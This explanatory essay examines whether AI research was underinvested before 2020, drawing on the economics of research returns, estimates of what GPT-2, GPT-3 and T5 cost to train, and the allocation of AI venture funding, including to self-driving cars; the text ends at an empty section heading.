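# Was AI research underinvested before 2020? The evidence on spending, returns and catch-up

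## What it means to say AI was underinvested before 2020

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that companies, universities and governments spent far too little on AI research before 2020, given what researchers already knew. In 2020 the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a program that writes text. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay from the same year, cites an estimate of about $5 million for the computing used to train it. Within a few years companies were spending billions of dollars on its far more capable successors. The argument is that if money could buy an improvement of that size in 2022, perhaps it could have bought much of it in 2017, and not spending it then was a mistake.

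The answer bears on whether AI advances smoothly or in jumps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, explains that smooth progress gives people time to test weaker systems and prepare, while jumps give hardly any warning. In a published discussion with fellow AI risk researchers Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano attributed the fast progress of Go-playing programs to "extremely little investment" beforehand. If language models were similarly underfunded, their leap after 2020 is a poor guide to future progress now that the field has plenty of money.

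### Models, training and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results to the next layer. A network's size is its number of parameters, and GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2.

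The network's parameters start at random values and are adjusted by training rather than set by hand. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Any document already contains the correct next token at each point, so developers can train on huge quantities of ordinary writing without paying people to label it.

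A training run is one complete process of fitting a model to its data, and compute is the amount of calculation it takes. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The price given for a training run normally covers only compute, but salaries and earlier experiments can add a lot. For GPT-3, *Are we in an AI overhang?* adds perhaps $10 million of labour to the $5 million of compute.

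Money bears directly on the dispute because it pays for compute. A developer can buy or rent more chips and run them for longer to train a larger network on more text. Improvement that comes this way, with no new method, is a scale-up. Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods themselves, which then reach the same performance with less compute. More funding adds chips on a fairly predictable schedule, but it leads to discoveries much less reliably.

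### Four claims in one phrase

Underinvestment means spending less on something than its expected return, judged at the time and adjusted for risk, would justify. The expected return is what people could reasonably predict before trying a project, which may differ from the realised return it later produced. People who call AI underinvested do not always mean this, and they use the phrase for at least four different claims.

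"Underinvested" could mean that total AI spending was too low. That total includes spending on self-driving cars, speech recognition, robotics, image search, university groups and much else, and the success of one branch does not show that the others should have received more.

A different complaint is that money went to the wrong kinds of AI. On this view, total spending may have been adequate or even generous, but more of it should have gone to large language models, which got very little. *Are we in an AI overhang?* points to Waymo, a self-driving car company that was much further from market but was raising money in rounds of $2 billion, each enough to pay for the compute of about 400 GPT-3s. But spreading bets is not in itself a mistake. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that nobody can rank lines of research with much confidence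 at the outset, so it makes sense to begin with a wide variety and drop the weaker ones as information comes in. Anyone making this complaint therefore needs to say by what date the evidence should have narrowed the field.

The claim that AI was underinvested may also mean that spending was too low given what people knew then, which is the sense that fits the definition of underinvestment. Testing it requires reconstructing what a well-informed funder in 2018, for example, could have read, believed and doubted, and then calculating whether spending more would have looked worthwhile.

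"Underinvested" may also mean that spending was too low given what everyone knows now. That is true of nearly all research that later succeeded, and it does not show that anyone made an error. A related idea is an overhang, a stock of usable resources, such as chips, data or money, that could already support much better AI but that nobody is using for that purpose. In the definition given by *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an overhang persists because no one has realised that the better system is possible. A large overhang can therefore exist even if no funder made a bad decision given the information available.

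Someone can consistently think that language models got too little investment in 2019, judging by the evidence available then, and that AI as a whole got about enough.

### Private and social returns

Whether investment was too low also depends on whose return counts. The private return is the gain to whoever pays for the research. The social return is the gain to everyone, including the funder, imitators and users. Two papers from around 1960 gave the classic explanation of why the two returns differ in research.

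In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued that private firms on their own would fund too little basic research, because nobody can predict where its results will prove useful and much of the benefit falls to firms that did not pay. Albuquerque (2008), in *Apresentação*, his introduction to a Brazilian reprint, traces this argument to externalities, the effects of a decision on people who had no part in it. Nelson expected companies with a wide range of products to fund the most, since an unexpected finding is more likely to suit some part of their business. He also noted that a firm may have good reason to turn down a project even when it expects great demand for the invention. Given the state of scientific knowledge, the expected costs may exceed the expected revenue until further research brings the costs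 down.

Kenneth Arrow reached a similar conclusion by treating research as the production of information. He argued that a competitive market would fund too little research because it is risky, its owner can capture only part of its value, and information costs no more to produce for a million users than for one.

His rule was that a risky project is worth doing if its expected return beats the market rate, however widely the outcomes vary, though he added that this rests on some unstated assumptions. An inventor whom one failure would ruin cannot follow the rule. Insurers won't cover the risk either, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act, imperfectly, as its own insurer. *Are we in an AI overhang?* put research and development (R&D) at Google, Amazon and Microsoft at about $20 billion a year each, so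 the $5 million of compute for GPT-3 was about one four-thousandth of one company's annual R&D budget. Fear of losing that sum, or several times as much, therefore explains little of any underinvestment by these companies. It explains more about a university department or a young company. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes the same difficulty in "big science", where the equipment is very expensive and a sponsor may hesitate to stake most of its money on a project that is unlikely to succeed.

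It is harder to get around the problem that firms capture only part of the value of their research. A buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, and once he has seen it he no longer needs to pay. Patents help only in part, since using information tends to reveal it and employees carry it from firm to firm. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing research, adds that knowing something can be done is an important step towards discovering how, and that patents matter less in computing than in pharmaceuticals. A laboratory that publishes a striking result from a large model gives every rival that step for free. *Are we in an AI overhang?* noted that trained models also lacked intellectual property protection, so several companies with similar models might compete the profit away. The essay treated this as a minor obstacle,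 however, because there were plenty of older, human-driven systems to replace.

Information is also hard to price. Society gains most when everyone can use a discovery for only the cost of passing it on, but the discoverer earns nothing at that price. Any price high enough to reward the discoverer excludes some users.

Arrow then considered an invention that lowers the cost of making a product. Let *P* be the profit a monopolist earns before the invention and *P′* the profit it could earn afterwards. If the cost reduction is large enough, an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry can collect all of *P′*. The monopolist gains only *P′* − *P*, because it already had *P*. Existing profits therefore weaken the motive to innovate, although Arrow granted that a monopolist may be able to capture more of the value. He also found that an inventor collects the entire realised benefit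 of a modest cost reduction but only part of the benefit of a radical one, because a radical one lowers the price and customers keep the difference. He tentatively concluded that there is a bias against major inventions. If large language models were a radical invention in his sense, private funders had more reason to pass them over than to pass over modest improvements, and companies with a lucrative older product had more reason still. The theory does not establish that this motive influenced any particular company.

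The National Research Council describes ways in which competition can also produce too much research. A firm may fund research on a slightly better product mainly to take a rival's customers. Many firms may pursue the same large prize, each ignoring how its entry reduces the others' chances. A firm may also spend heavily to finish six months earlier when consumers gain little from the earlier date. The council concluded that underinvestment is still the more likely net result, except where interest rates are very high and extra money adds little knowledge. A field could move from underinvestment to overinvestment quickly once rivals agree on what the prize is.

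Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used changes in US tax incentives to isolate the causal effect of R&D, and found gross social returns at least twice as high as private ones. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and reported that the ratio of marginal social to marginal private returns had risen from 3 to 4. Both estimates are averages across US firms and all kinds of R&D, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

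### A toy example

Suppose a project costs 5, in any unit, and has a 10% chance of success. Success returns 30 to the funder and 300 to society as a whole, including the funder. Failure returns nothing.

| Outcome | Chance | Net gain to funder | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 30 − 5 = 25 | 300 − 5 = 295 |
| Failure | 90% | −5 | −5 |
| Expected value | | 3 − 5 = −2 | 30 − 5 = 25 |

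A company that funds the project expects to lose 2, while society gains 25 on average. Companies therefore have good reason to decline, and society underinvests. Being larger does not solve this. A firm that runs ten such projects spends 50, expects one success worth 30 to it, and so expects to lose 20. Spreading bets addresses the risk in Arrow's account, but the firm still captures too little of the value to make the projects profitable.

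If the project turns the funder's 5 into 30 and rivals copy it, people will think it was an obvious bet and ask why other companies declined it, even if its chance of success beforehand was only 10%. The success does give some evidence about whether 10% was the right estimate. An observer who had thought 10% and 20% equally plausible should, after one success, consider 20% twice as likely as 10%. At 20%, the funder could expect 6 back for its 5, so the project would have been a good private bet from the start. One success is far from proof, though, and people rarely look back at the similar projects that failed, which would help settle the question.

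The funder breaks even when the chance of success is 5/30, about 17%, while society breaks even at 5/300, under 2%. Between those figures, the project is worthwhile for society but not for the funder. The example generously assumes that society receives ten times what the funder does, and a smaller ratio narrows the range. If society received four times as much, roughly the ratio that Lucking and colleagues found, it would break even at about 4%.

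Real funders cannot look up the 10% probability. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) concluded that he and Arrow had not properly understood the problem with treating the uncertainty of research as a well-behaved set of probabilities, which he came to see as a serious flaw in the early theory. Often the people involved had not imagined the path that events took, let alone assigned it a probability. This criticism applies somewhat less to break-even points than to a single estimate, because one can ask whether a sensible person in 2018 might have put the chance of a commercially valuable giant language model above 17%, or below 2%, without knowing the exact figure. But the payoffs in the calculation are guesses too.

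People disagree even about whether AI is good or bad for society overall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues for sudden progress in the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, thinks AI will probably destroy the world. If the expected harm is large enough, any spending on AI is too much. Calling AI underinvested from society's point of view therefore assumes that its benefits exceed its harms. The narrower claim that companies passed up a profit doesn't require that assumption.

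### Five questions for a judge

To decide whether AI was underinvested before 2020, a judge has to answer five questions.

1. Was spending small relative to means? A funder that could not afford a bigger project did not neglect it. A small share of a large budget is weak evidence by itself, because rich companies also spend next to nothing on thousands of ideas that deserve no more.

2. Were good results known? The expected return depends on the evidence available on the day of the decision, so a result from 2021 cannot count against a budget from 2018. It also matters who knew, since a finding inside one laboratory could not guide a funder outside it.

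3. Could more money have been used? This is Nelson's point about the state of scientific knowledge. If chips, data, engineers or methods were the limit, a larger budget might have bought little except higher prices and salaries.

4. Was the expected return high enough? The comparison is with the best other use of the same money, and the answer may differ for the company and for society, as it does in the toy example.

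5. Did money produce the later gains? If the models of 2020 to 2023 improved mainly through scale-up, an earlier budget might have brought the improvement forward. If they improved mainly through algorithmic progress, more chips in 2017 would have gone into running the methods of 2017, and the case for more spending would have to rest on paying for research into better ones.

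## How much the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era training runs cost

Published figures for the same training run can differ by a factor of ten or more. Estimates for GPT-2 range from $4,000 to $43,000, and those for T5, a language model that Google published in 2019, from $80,000 to over $1.3 million. Most of the gap comes from what each estimate includes and whose prices it uses. This matters for judging whether spending was small relative to what a developer could afford, because a run that cost Google little could still be too expensive for a start-up.

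### Pricing one run

When a developer has disclosed how many chips a training run used and for how long, the easiest way to estimate its cost is to multiply the chip-hours by a rental price. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) did this for GPT-2, which reportedly took 32 TPUs (chips that Google designs for neural networks) one week, or 5,376 chip-hours. The run cost $12,902 at $2.40 an hour, the price for chips that the provider could take back at any moment, and $43,008 at the ordinary price of $8. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. The same paper priced BERT, a Google language model from 2018, at $2,074 to $6,912 on TPUs and $3,751 to $12,571 on graphics processors (GPUs).

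The chip-hours are often unknown, and the estimator then has to calculate them by dividing the training compute by the chip's speed. Chips rarely reach their advertised peak speed, partly because they wait for data from memory and from each other, so the estimator also needs a utilisation rate, the share of peak speed that the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumed 35% for every model, and halving that rate would double the estimated cost.

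Rental prices include the provider's profit, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, regarded them as an upper bound on a run's actual cost. Large developers usually own their chips or negotiate a private rate, so it is better to estimate their costs by amortising the hardware, which means charging each run only for the share of the hardware's value it used up. The 2023 study assumed that chips last two years, so a one-month run accounted for one twenty-fourth of their price.

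Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, refined this. In their model, chips lose value steadily as newer ones offer more speed for the money, and each year of use costs about 32% of the hardware's value at the start of training. They also counted the rest of the server, the network between servers and the electricity. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gave costs about twice as high on average. The gap is widest for developers that make their own chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*, which used rental prices, put Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million, while Cottier and colleagues put it at $30 million.

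Few developers have published training costs that can be used to check these methods. One exception is Meta, which built OPT-175B in 2022 to replicate GPT-3. The model's training log lists 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million for this run with their rental method and $700,000 with their amortised method. They say an amortised estimate may be too high or too low by a factor of three or four if the developer used GPUs, and by a factor of five if it used TPUs, so a twofold difference between two models' estimates is weak evidence that one cost more to train.

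### Experiments, failed runs and staff

Developing a model takes many runs, most of which nobody uses afterwards. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of one of their own projects, a model for analysing sentence structure. Training it once cost $52 to $175 at rental prices. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over 172 days and cost $103,000 to $350,000, about 2,000 times as much.

The multiple is far smaller for large models, because developers can experiment mostly on small versions and train the full-size model only a few times. In *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020) guessed that Google trained the largest T5 two or three times and smaller ones hundreds of times, at a total list price of perhaps $10 million, or under eight times the cost of one large run. Cottier and colleagues estimated total compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of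 2.2. The small published versions of GPT-3 used 14% as much compute as the main run, so the multiple for that model is at least 1.14. Meta's engineers put the total for OPT-175B at roughly twice its largest run.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of four large models, including GPT-3. This includes the company shares in the staff's pay. Without the shares, the range was 19% to 33%.

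### Estimates for six models

The table collects published estimates for the best-known models of the period. The Epoch AI figures come from its running list of large models and are in 2023 dollars. Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time* republishes a data set that matches Stanford HAI's rental-price estimates for the models both list. *An Overview on Language Models* (2023) is a survey that took its costs from earlier publications.

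| Model and year | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | $600,000 | One run, amortised hardware and energy | Epoch AI |
| BERT-base, 2018 | $2,074–$6,912 | One run, rented TPUs | Strubell and colleagues, 2019 |
| BERT-Large, 2018 | $3,288 | One run, rental prices | Voronoi |
| BERT, 340 million parameters | $10,000 | One run, list rental price | Sharir and colleagues, 2020 |
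| BERT, 340 million parameters | $200,000 | Two configurations, ten runs each | Sharir and colleagues, 2020 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | $12,902–$43,008 | One run, rented TPUs | Strubell and colleagues, 2019 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | $4,000 | One run, amortised hardware and energy | Epoch AI |
| Megatron-LM (8.3 billion parameters), 2019 | $100,000 | One run, amortised hardware and energy | Epoch AI |
| T5 (11 billion parameters), 2019 | Over $1.3 million | One run, list rental price | Sharir and colleagues, 2020 |
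| T5 (11 billion parameters), 2019 | $80,000 | One run, amortised hardware and energy | Epoch AI |
| GPT-3, 2020 | $2 million | One run, amortised hardware and energy | Epoch AI |
| GPT-3, 2020 | $4.3 million | One run, rental prices | Voronoi |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Over $4.6 million | Training cost, from an earlier publication | *An Overview on Language Models* |

The two T5 figures differ by a factor of sixteen, but both may be about right. Google does not sell TPUs, and Cottier and colleagues estimated that each one cost the company about $5,000. Google could therefore train T5 for roughly the lower figure, while an outsider renting the same chips at list price would have paid the higher one. Sharir and colleagues, who worked at the start-up AI21 Labs, remarked that few companies could afford that much. The $4,000 figure for GPT-2 may be too low for the same reason. If that run used TPUs, OpenAI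 could only have rented them, so it probably paid more than an estimate based on Google's production costs.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is the least certain entry. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that followed GPT-3's release, repeats an OpenAI estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 7.5 petaflop/s-days, which is about 250 times less. Epoch AI's cost estimate of $600,000 fits the larger count better. It works out to about $320 per petaflop/s-day, in the same region as the $550 implied by Epoch AI's GPT-3 figures. With the smaller count, it would be $80,000 per petaflop/s-day, which is hard to believe even for 2017 hardware. The dollar figure may therefore be sound even if Epoch AI's compute figure is wrong.

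### GPT-3 step by step

GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones estimated the cost of a petaflop/s-day from the price of Nvidia's V100 data-centre GPU. He assumed that each chip cost $10,000 and ran at 30 trillion operations a second. Sustaining one petaflop (1,000 trillion operations) a second therefore takes about 33 chips, which cost about $333,000. If they last one year, that is about $900 a day, which he rounded to $1,000. At that rate, GPT-3's compute cost about $3.6 million.

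Jones then looked for the cheapest hardware that could do the same arithmetic, and chose a gaming card that cost $1,000 and had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Eight of those provide a petaflop a second for $8,000, or about $22 a day when spread over a year. He rounded this to $25, at which price GPT-3 would have cost only $91,000. He doubted that anyone could reach that price, and strongly suspected that there were other bottlenecks, since otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

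His doubt was well founded. About a factor of ten between his two prices comes from the gaming card's lower price and a factor of four from its higher assumed speed. But the V100 has the same peak speed, 125 trillion operations a second, according to the specifications that Cottier and colleagues list. Jones's figure of 30 trillion for the V100 is 24% of that peak because it left out the tensor cores, the circuits that make the higher speed possible. The $25 price also assumes that the gaming card runs at its full peak all year. At the 35% that Epoch AI assumed, the cost would rise from $91,000 to $260,000, before any spending on servers, networking or electricity.

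Inputs from the other studies allow a more careful estimate for the V100. At 35% of peak performance, training GPT-3 needed about two million chip-hours, or 228 chips running for a year. Cottier and colleagues found a V100 selling for $11,458 in 2018, and adding their mark-ups for the rest of the server and the network brings the price to about $23,800 per chip. Strubell and colleagues give 2019 rental prices for the same chip. The estimate depends on whether the developer buys or rents the chips.

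| How the developer pays for the same two million chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rents at the ordinary price, $2.48 an hour | $5.0 million |
| Rents chips that the provider can take back, $0.74 an hour | $1.5 million |
| Buys and writes the hardware off in one year | $5.4 million |
| Buys and writes it off over two years | $2.7 million |
| Buys and charges the run 32% of the price for each year of use | $1.8 million |

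Electricity would add a little to the three purchase figures. Nearly every published estimate for GPT-3 falls between $1.5 million and $5.4 million, so the main disagreement is about how to count the cost. The interruptible rental price is probably too low, because a run that uses thousands of chips together is disrupted whenever the provider withdraws a few of them.

Buying the hardware takes far more money up front. If GPT-3 trained for 33 days, the median in Cottier and colleagues' data, its two million chip-hours would have required about 2,500 chips. Buying those with their servers and network would have cost around $60 million. A company that already had such a cluster, or could rent one from a cloud provider, could do the run for a small fraction of that. A newcomer with neither option would have had to pay the whole sum and find other uses for the machines afterwards.

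Counting experiments as well as the final training run roughly doubles the compute cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortised hardware for GPT-3's entire development cost about $4 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total development cost of the four models they studied, which implies that the whole GPT-3 project cost $6 million to $9 million, including salaries.

Jones guessed from the author list and OpenAI's size that labour cost $10 million, which brings his total to about $15 million. At the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, $330,000 a year, $10 million would employ 30 people full time for a year. They counted 25 contributors and assumed that a typical one spent a fifth of their working time on the project, equivalent to five full-time people. OpenAI also had to pay its researchers for the rest of their time, some of which presumably went into ideas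 that made GPT-3 possible. The lower estimate is a reasonable estimate of the project's cost alone, while the higher one is closer to the cost of keeping a team capable of doing it. However, the higher one is only a guess, and Cottier and colleagues warn that their own pay figures may be unreliable for OpenAI's early years.

### Against larger budgets

GPT-3 was expensive for a language model, but OpenAI had already spent that much on a program that played the video game Dota 2. Epoch AI estimates that a single training run of that program, OpenAI Five, cost $4 million, compared with $2 million for GPT-3. OpenAI described OpenAI Five in December 2019, five months before GPT-3. Given the margins of error, the two runs may have cost about the same. Epoch AI also estimates that AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, cost 150 times as much as GPT-2 did in 2019. Even if the true ratio was 50, DeepMind paid far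 more for a run that played Go than OpenAI later paid for its best language model. At least two AI laboratories could therefore afford sums of this size before 2020, and they spent them on other projects.

According to a comment below Jones's essay, OpenAI had nothing like DeepMind's headcount or long-term funding from Google, and its bet on large models was the kind a start-up makes. A few million dollars for one run was a serious commitment for such a company, but not for the largest technology firms. Even Jones's full $15 million was less than 0.05% of what he thought Google, Amazon or Microsoft each spent in a year on R&D and capital equipment.

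University researchers had far less to spend. Strubell and colleagues calculated that buying the GPUs for their sentence-analysis project would have cost $145,000, about half the price of renting them on demand. They urged governments to build shared computing centres because individual groups struggled to pay for either. One run of T5 at list price cost nine times as much as those GPUs. Academics built few very large language models before 2020 more because they lacked money than because they failed to see the models' value.

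GPT-3 cost far less than large scientific and engineering programmes. *The Scaling Hypothesis* put it at roughly one ten-thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and a model a hundred times as expensive at one hundredth. Jones noted that a programme with the same share of the economy as the Apollo Moon landings would cost about $1 trillion today. Governments paid for both programmes because of military or political rivalry, so neither is much of a guide to what a company should have risked on an unproven product. But the comparison does show that a government that wanted a model like GPT-3, or a company the size of Google, could have afforded one. Later spending supports this. Epoch AI's list puts Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, at $500 million, 250 times its figure for GPT-3.

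## Where AI investment went before 2020

Investment figures suggest that AI as a whole was not short of money before 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for a few million dollars at a time when investors were putting tens of billions a year into AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), from Stanford University's annual compilation of AI statistics, counted $1.3 billion of investment in AI start-ups in 2010 and $40.4 billion in 2018. ITIF (2022), a think tank in Washington, reports that AI start-ups took about 3% of the world's venture capital (money that funds put into young private companies in return for shares) in 2012, 15% in 2016 and over 21% in 2020.

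### How much, and who counted it

Corporate investment is a wider measure that adds takeovers, minority stakes and share offerings to the money that start-ups raise. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (AI Index, 2021) and the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) give very different totals for the same years, shown below in billions of dollars.

| Year | 2021 edition | 2026 edition |
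|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 14.6 |
| 2014 | – | 19.0 |
| 2015 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 17.7 | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 44.1 | 53.7 |
| 2018 | 43.8 | 79.6 |
| 2019 | 48.9 | 103.3 |

The 2019 edition gave a third total for 2019, over $70 billion. VentureBeat (2019) broke this down into $37 billion for start-ups, $34 billion for takeovers, $5 billion for share offerings and $2 billion for minority stakes. The 2021 edition put start-up funding in that year at $38.7 billion, almost the same, but takeovers at only $8.5 billion. The two editions therefore differ mainly in which takeovers they counted as AI-related.

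It is hard to judge consistently which deals count as AI investment. The 2021 edition's examples of AI acquisitions include Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment for data centres, and Capgemini's purchase of the engineering consultancy Altran. The 2019 edition counted the 2014 share offering of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. That offering raised about $25 billion, more than the 2026 edition's total for AI investment in 2014, so the later edition must have left it out.

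Takeovers are a poor measure of research spending because most of the money goes to the previous owners. The OECD leaves them out of its own series for this reason, as its methodological note *Preqin data* explains. Start-up funding is a better measure of new money, and it is the figure on which the two AI Index editions agree.

Estimates of AI start-up funding depend on what counts as an AI company. The OECD's method searches company descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles", so a firm can be counted because it uses these terms to describe itself. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) warned that start-ups may increasingly have called themselves AI companies because investors were interested in AI. The 2019 AI Index acknowledged that some firms in such data only buy AI from others, and some do not use it at all.

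Estimates for past years also change as databases are updated. An OECD study from 2021, summarised in *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*, put AI venture capital in 2012 at under $3 billion. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* (2026) puts the 2012 figure at $8.3 billion, and notes that the data supplier often adds deals retroactively. More than a quarter of the deals in the OECD's 2019 analysis had no published amount, so the OECD estimated the missing amounts using averages from small deals.

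The largest omission is research that big companies pay for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Society* cites a McKinsey estimate that companies invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016. Large technology companies accounted for three-quarters of that total. About 70% of the total, or $18 billion to $27 billion, was internal corporate spending. No annual series tracks this internal spending, and company filings do not provide the missing figures. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports one R&D figure for the entire group and combines Waymo with unrelated ventures in a segment called Other Bets.

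The totals in the table are therefore an imprecise measure of AI research, since they include share purchases and companies with little AI but leave out most of what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook spent. Neither error changes the conclusion that money was plentiful, because even the lowest figure for 2019 is about $49 billion.

### What the money was for

The 2019 AI Index broke down start-up investment by use. Its note gives the period as January 2018 to October 2019.

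| Use | Investment | Share of start-up funding |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | $7.7 billion | 9.9% |
| Drugs, cancer and therapy | $4.7 billion | 6.1% |
| Face recognition | $4.7 billion | 6.0% |
| Video content | $3.6 billion | 4.5% |
| Fraud detection and finance | $3.1 billion | 3.9% |

These five uses received only 30% of the money. The rest went to many others, including industrial automation, retail, chips and property, so investors were diversifying much as Arrow thought they should in an uncertain field.

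Face recognition drew unusual interest in China, where 8.8% of the AI start-ups that raised money in the year to July 2019 worked on it. The data do not separate surveillance from other uses, such as unlocking phones or approving payments. According to the OECD's 2021 study, venture capital investment in health AI was $6 billion in 2019 and doubled to $12 billion in the first year of the pandemic.

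Investment in advertising and recommendation systems is harder to track, because the companies that gained most from them paid for the work internally. Toutiao, a Chinese service that chooses news and other content for each user, raised $3 billion in 2017, the largest investment in any AI start-up that year and equal to almost a fifth of the $16 billion that *Artificial Intelligence in Society* counted for AI start-ups worldwide. From 2012 to 2020, media, social platforms and marketing received 20% of AI venture capital in the European Union, 14% in China and 8% in the United States.

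Speech assistants barely appear in the investment data. Amazon and Google funded Alexa and Assistant from their own budgets, and the closest category in the AI Index combines speech recognition with dialogue and machine translation.

The technology companies also bought research teams. *Artificial Intelligence in Society* lists Google, Apple, Baidu, Facebook, Amazon, Intel, Microsoft, Twitter and Salesforce as the most frequent buyers of AI start-ups since 2010. McKinsey's estimate implies that acquisitions cost $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion in 2016. The estimate does not separate purchases of research laboratories, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, from purchases of working products.

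Governments spent much less than companies, at least in the West. The 2019 AI Index projected $4.98 billion of federal AI research in the United States for fiscal 2020, about $4 billion of it at the Defense Department. The defence figure comes from an AI-related keyword search of the Pentagon's budget request that matched 346 budget lines, so it probably includes projects in which AI played a small part. The National Science Foundation had the largest AI budget of any civilian agency, at $488 million. It had to support the whole academic field with that money, which would have paid for the compute of nearly a hundred GPT-3s.

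China's public spending is much less certain. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that state-backed investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, but doesn't say how much came before 2020. Tech Brew (2019) reported a Georgetown University finding that government AI investment, apparently China's, was tens of billions of dollars smaller than people had believed. One reason for the uncertainty is that governments announce programmes without later showing how much they spent, a problem the 2019 AI Index also raised.

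### The share for general language models

No data series measures investment in general language models before 2020. The OECD sorts AI companies into 20 industries, none of them for language models. Stanford HAI's figures for generative AI, the software that produces text, images or sound, start only in 2019. Although the OECD's generative AI category includes image tools as well as text, it received only about 2% of AI venture capital in 2022, two years after GPT-3 and just before the surge that followed ChatGPT.

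Published estimates of the training costs in the previous section come to about $1.5 million in total for single runs of GPT-2, Megatron-LM and T5, the best-known language models of 2019, even at the highest prices. If the full projects cost ten times as much, that is $15 million, or 0.03% of the lowest estimate of corporate AI investment that year. This percentage compares sizes and is not a true share, because Google and Nvidia paid for their models internally and the investment total excludes internal research. The $15 million also leaves out smaller language projects, but even if the real figure were fifty times higher, general language models would still be a tiny part of the field.

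### Self-driving cars

Self-driving received more venture money than any other use of AI, and it was further from a finished product than most. According to the OECD's 2021 study, companies working on driverless vehicles and related mobility technologies raised $95 billion between 2012 and 2020. Excluding the $19 billion raised in 2020, the total was $76 billion.

Self-driving alone received less, since "mobility" can be a very broad label. The largest mobility deals of spring 2020 in PitchBook's *Emerging Tech Report* (2020) included the delivery companies Instacart and Deliveroo. For autonomous vehicles alone, PitchBook counted $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2019. The AI Index figure of $7.7 billion works out to about $4 billion a year. A reasonable guess for the end of the decade is $4 billion to $7 billion a year from outside investors, plus whatever Alphabet was spending on Waymo,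 which did not take outside money until 2020.

Most of the growth came from bigger deals. *Artificial Intelligence in Society* found that self-driving companies received 87 investments in 2016 and 95 in 2017, while the average American deal grew from $20 million in 2016 to nearly $200 million in the first half of 2018. The OECD attributes much of the increase to the Japanese group SoftBank's $3.35 billion investment in Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors. Ford also put $1 billion into Argo AI.

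The Cruise deal shows how announced money can differ from money paid. According to GM, $2.25 billion of the $3.35 billion total was to come from SoftBank and $1.1 billion from GM itself. SoftBank owed only $900 million at the start, with the other $1.35 billion due when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. GM bought SoftBank out in 2022 and took over that commitment, so SoftBank never paid the second part. A database that recorded $3.35 billion from SoftBank in 2018 overstated what SoftBank had paid by a factor of nearly four.

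GM and Tesla missed their targets for robotaxis. In late 2017 GM told investors that it expected to launch them in dense cities in 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch in July of that year. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none that year. Waymo came closest. It had offered paid rides in the suburbs of Phoenix since December 2018, mostly with a safety driver at the wheel, and it opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Verdict quoted an engineer, Roger McCarthy, who said that the industry was still driving its cars in nearly ideal daytime conditions and that he expected their crash record to worsen in rain, snow and fog.

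Ford and Volkswagen closed the self-driving company Argo in 2022, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. Waymo, however, has extended its driverless service to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. The OECD reported in 2026 that venture investment in mobility and self-driving totaled $147.4 billion from 2012 to 2022 but had weakened in recent years. The technology took several years longer to work than investors expected in 2017, and most of them backed companies that did not succeed.

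### Was the money badly aimed?

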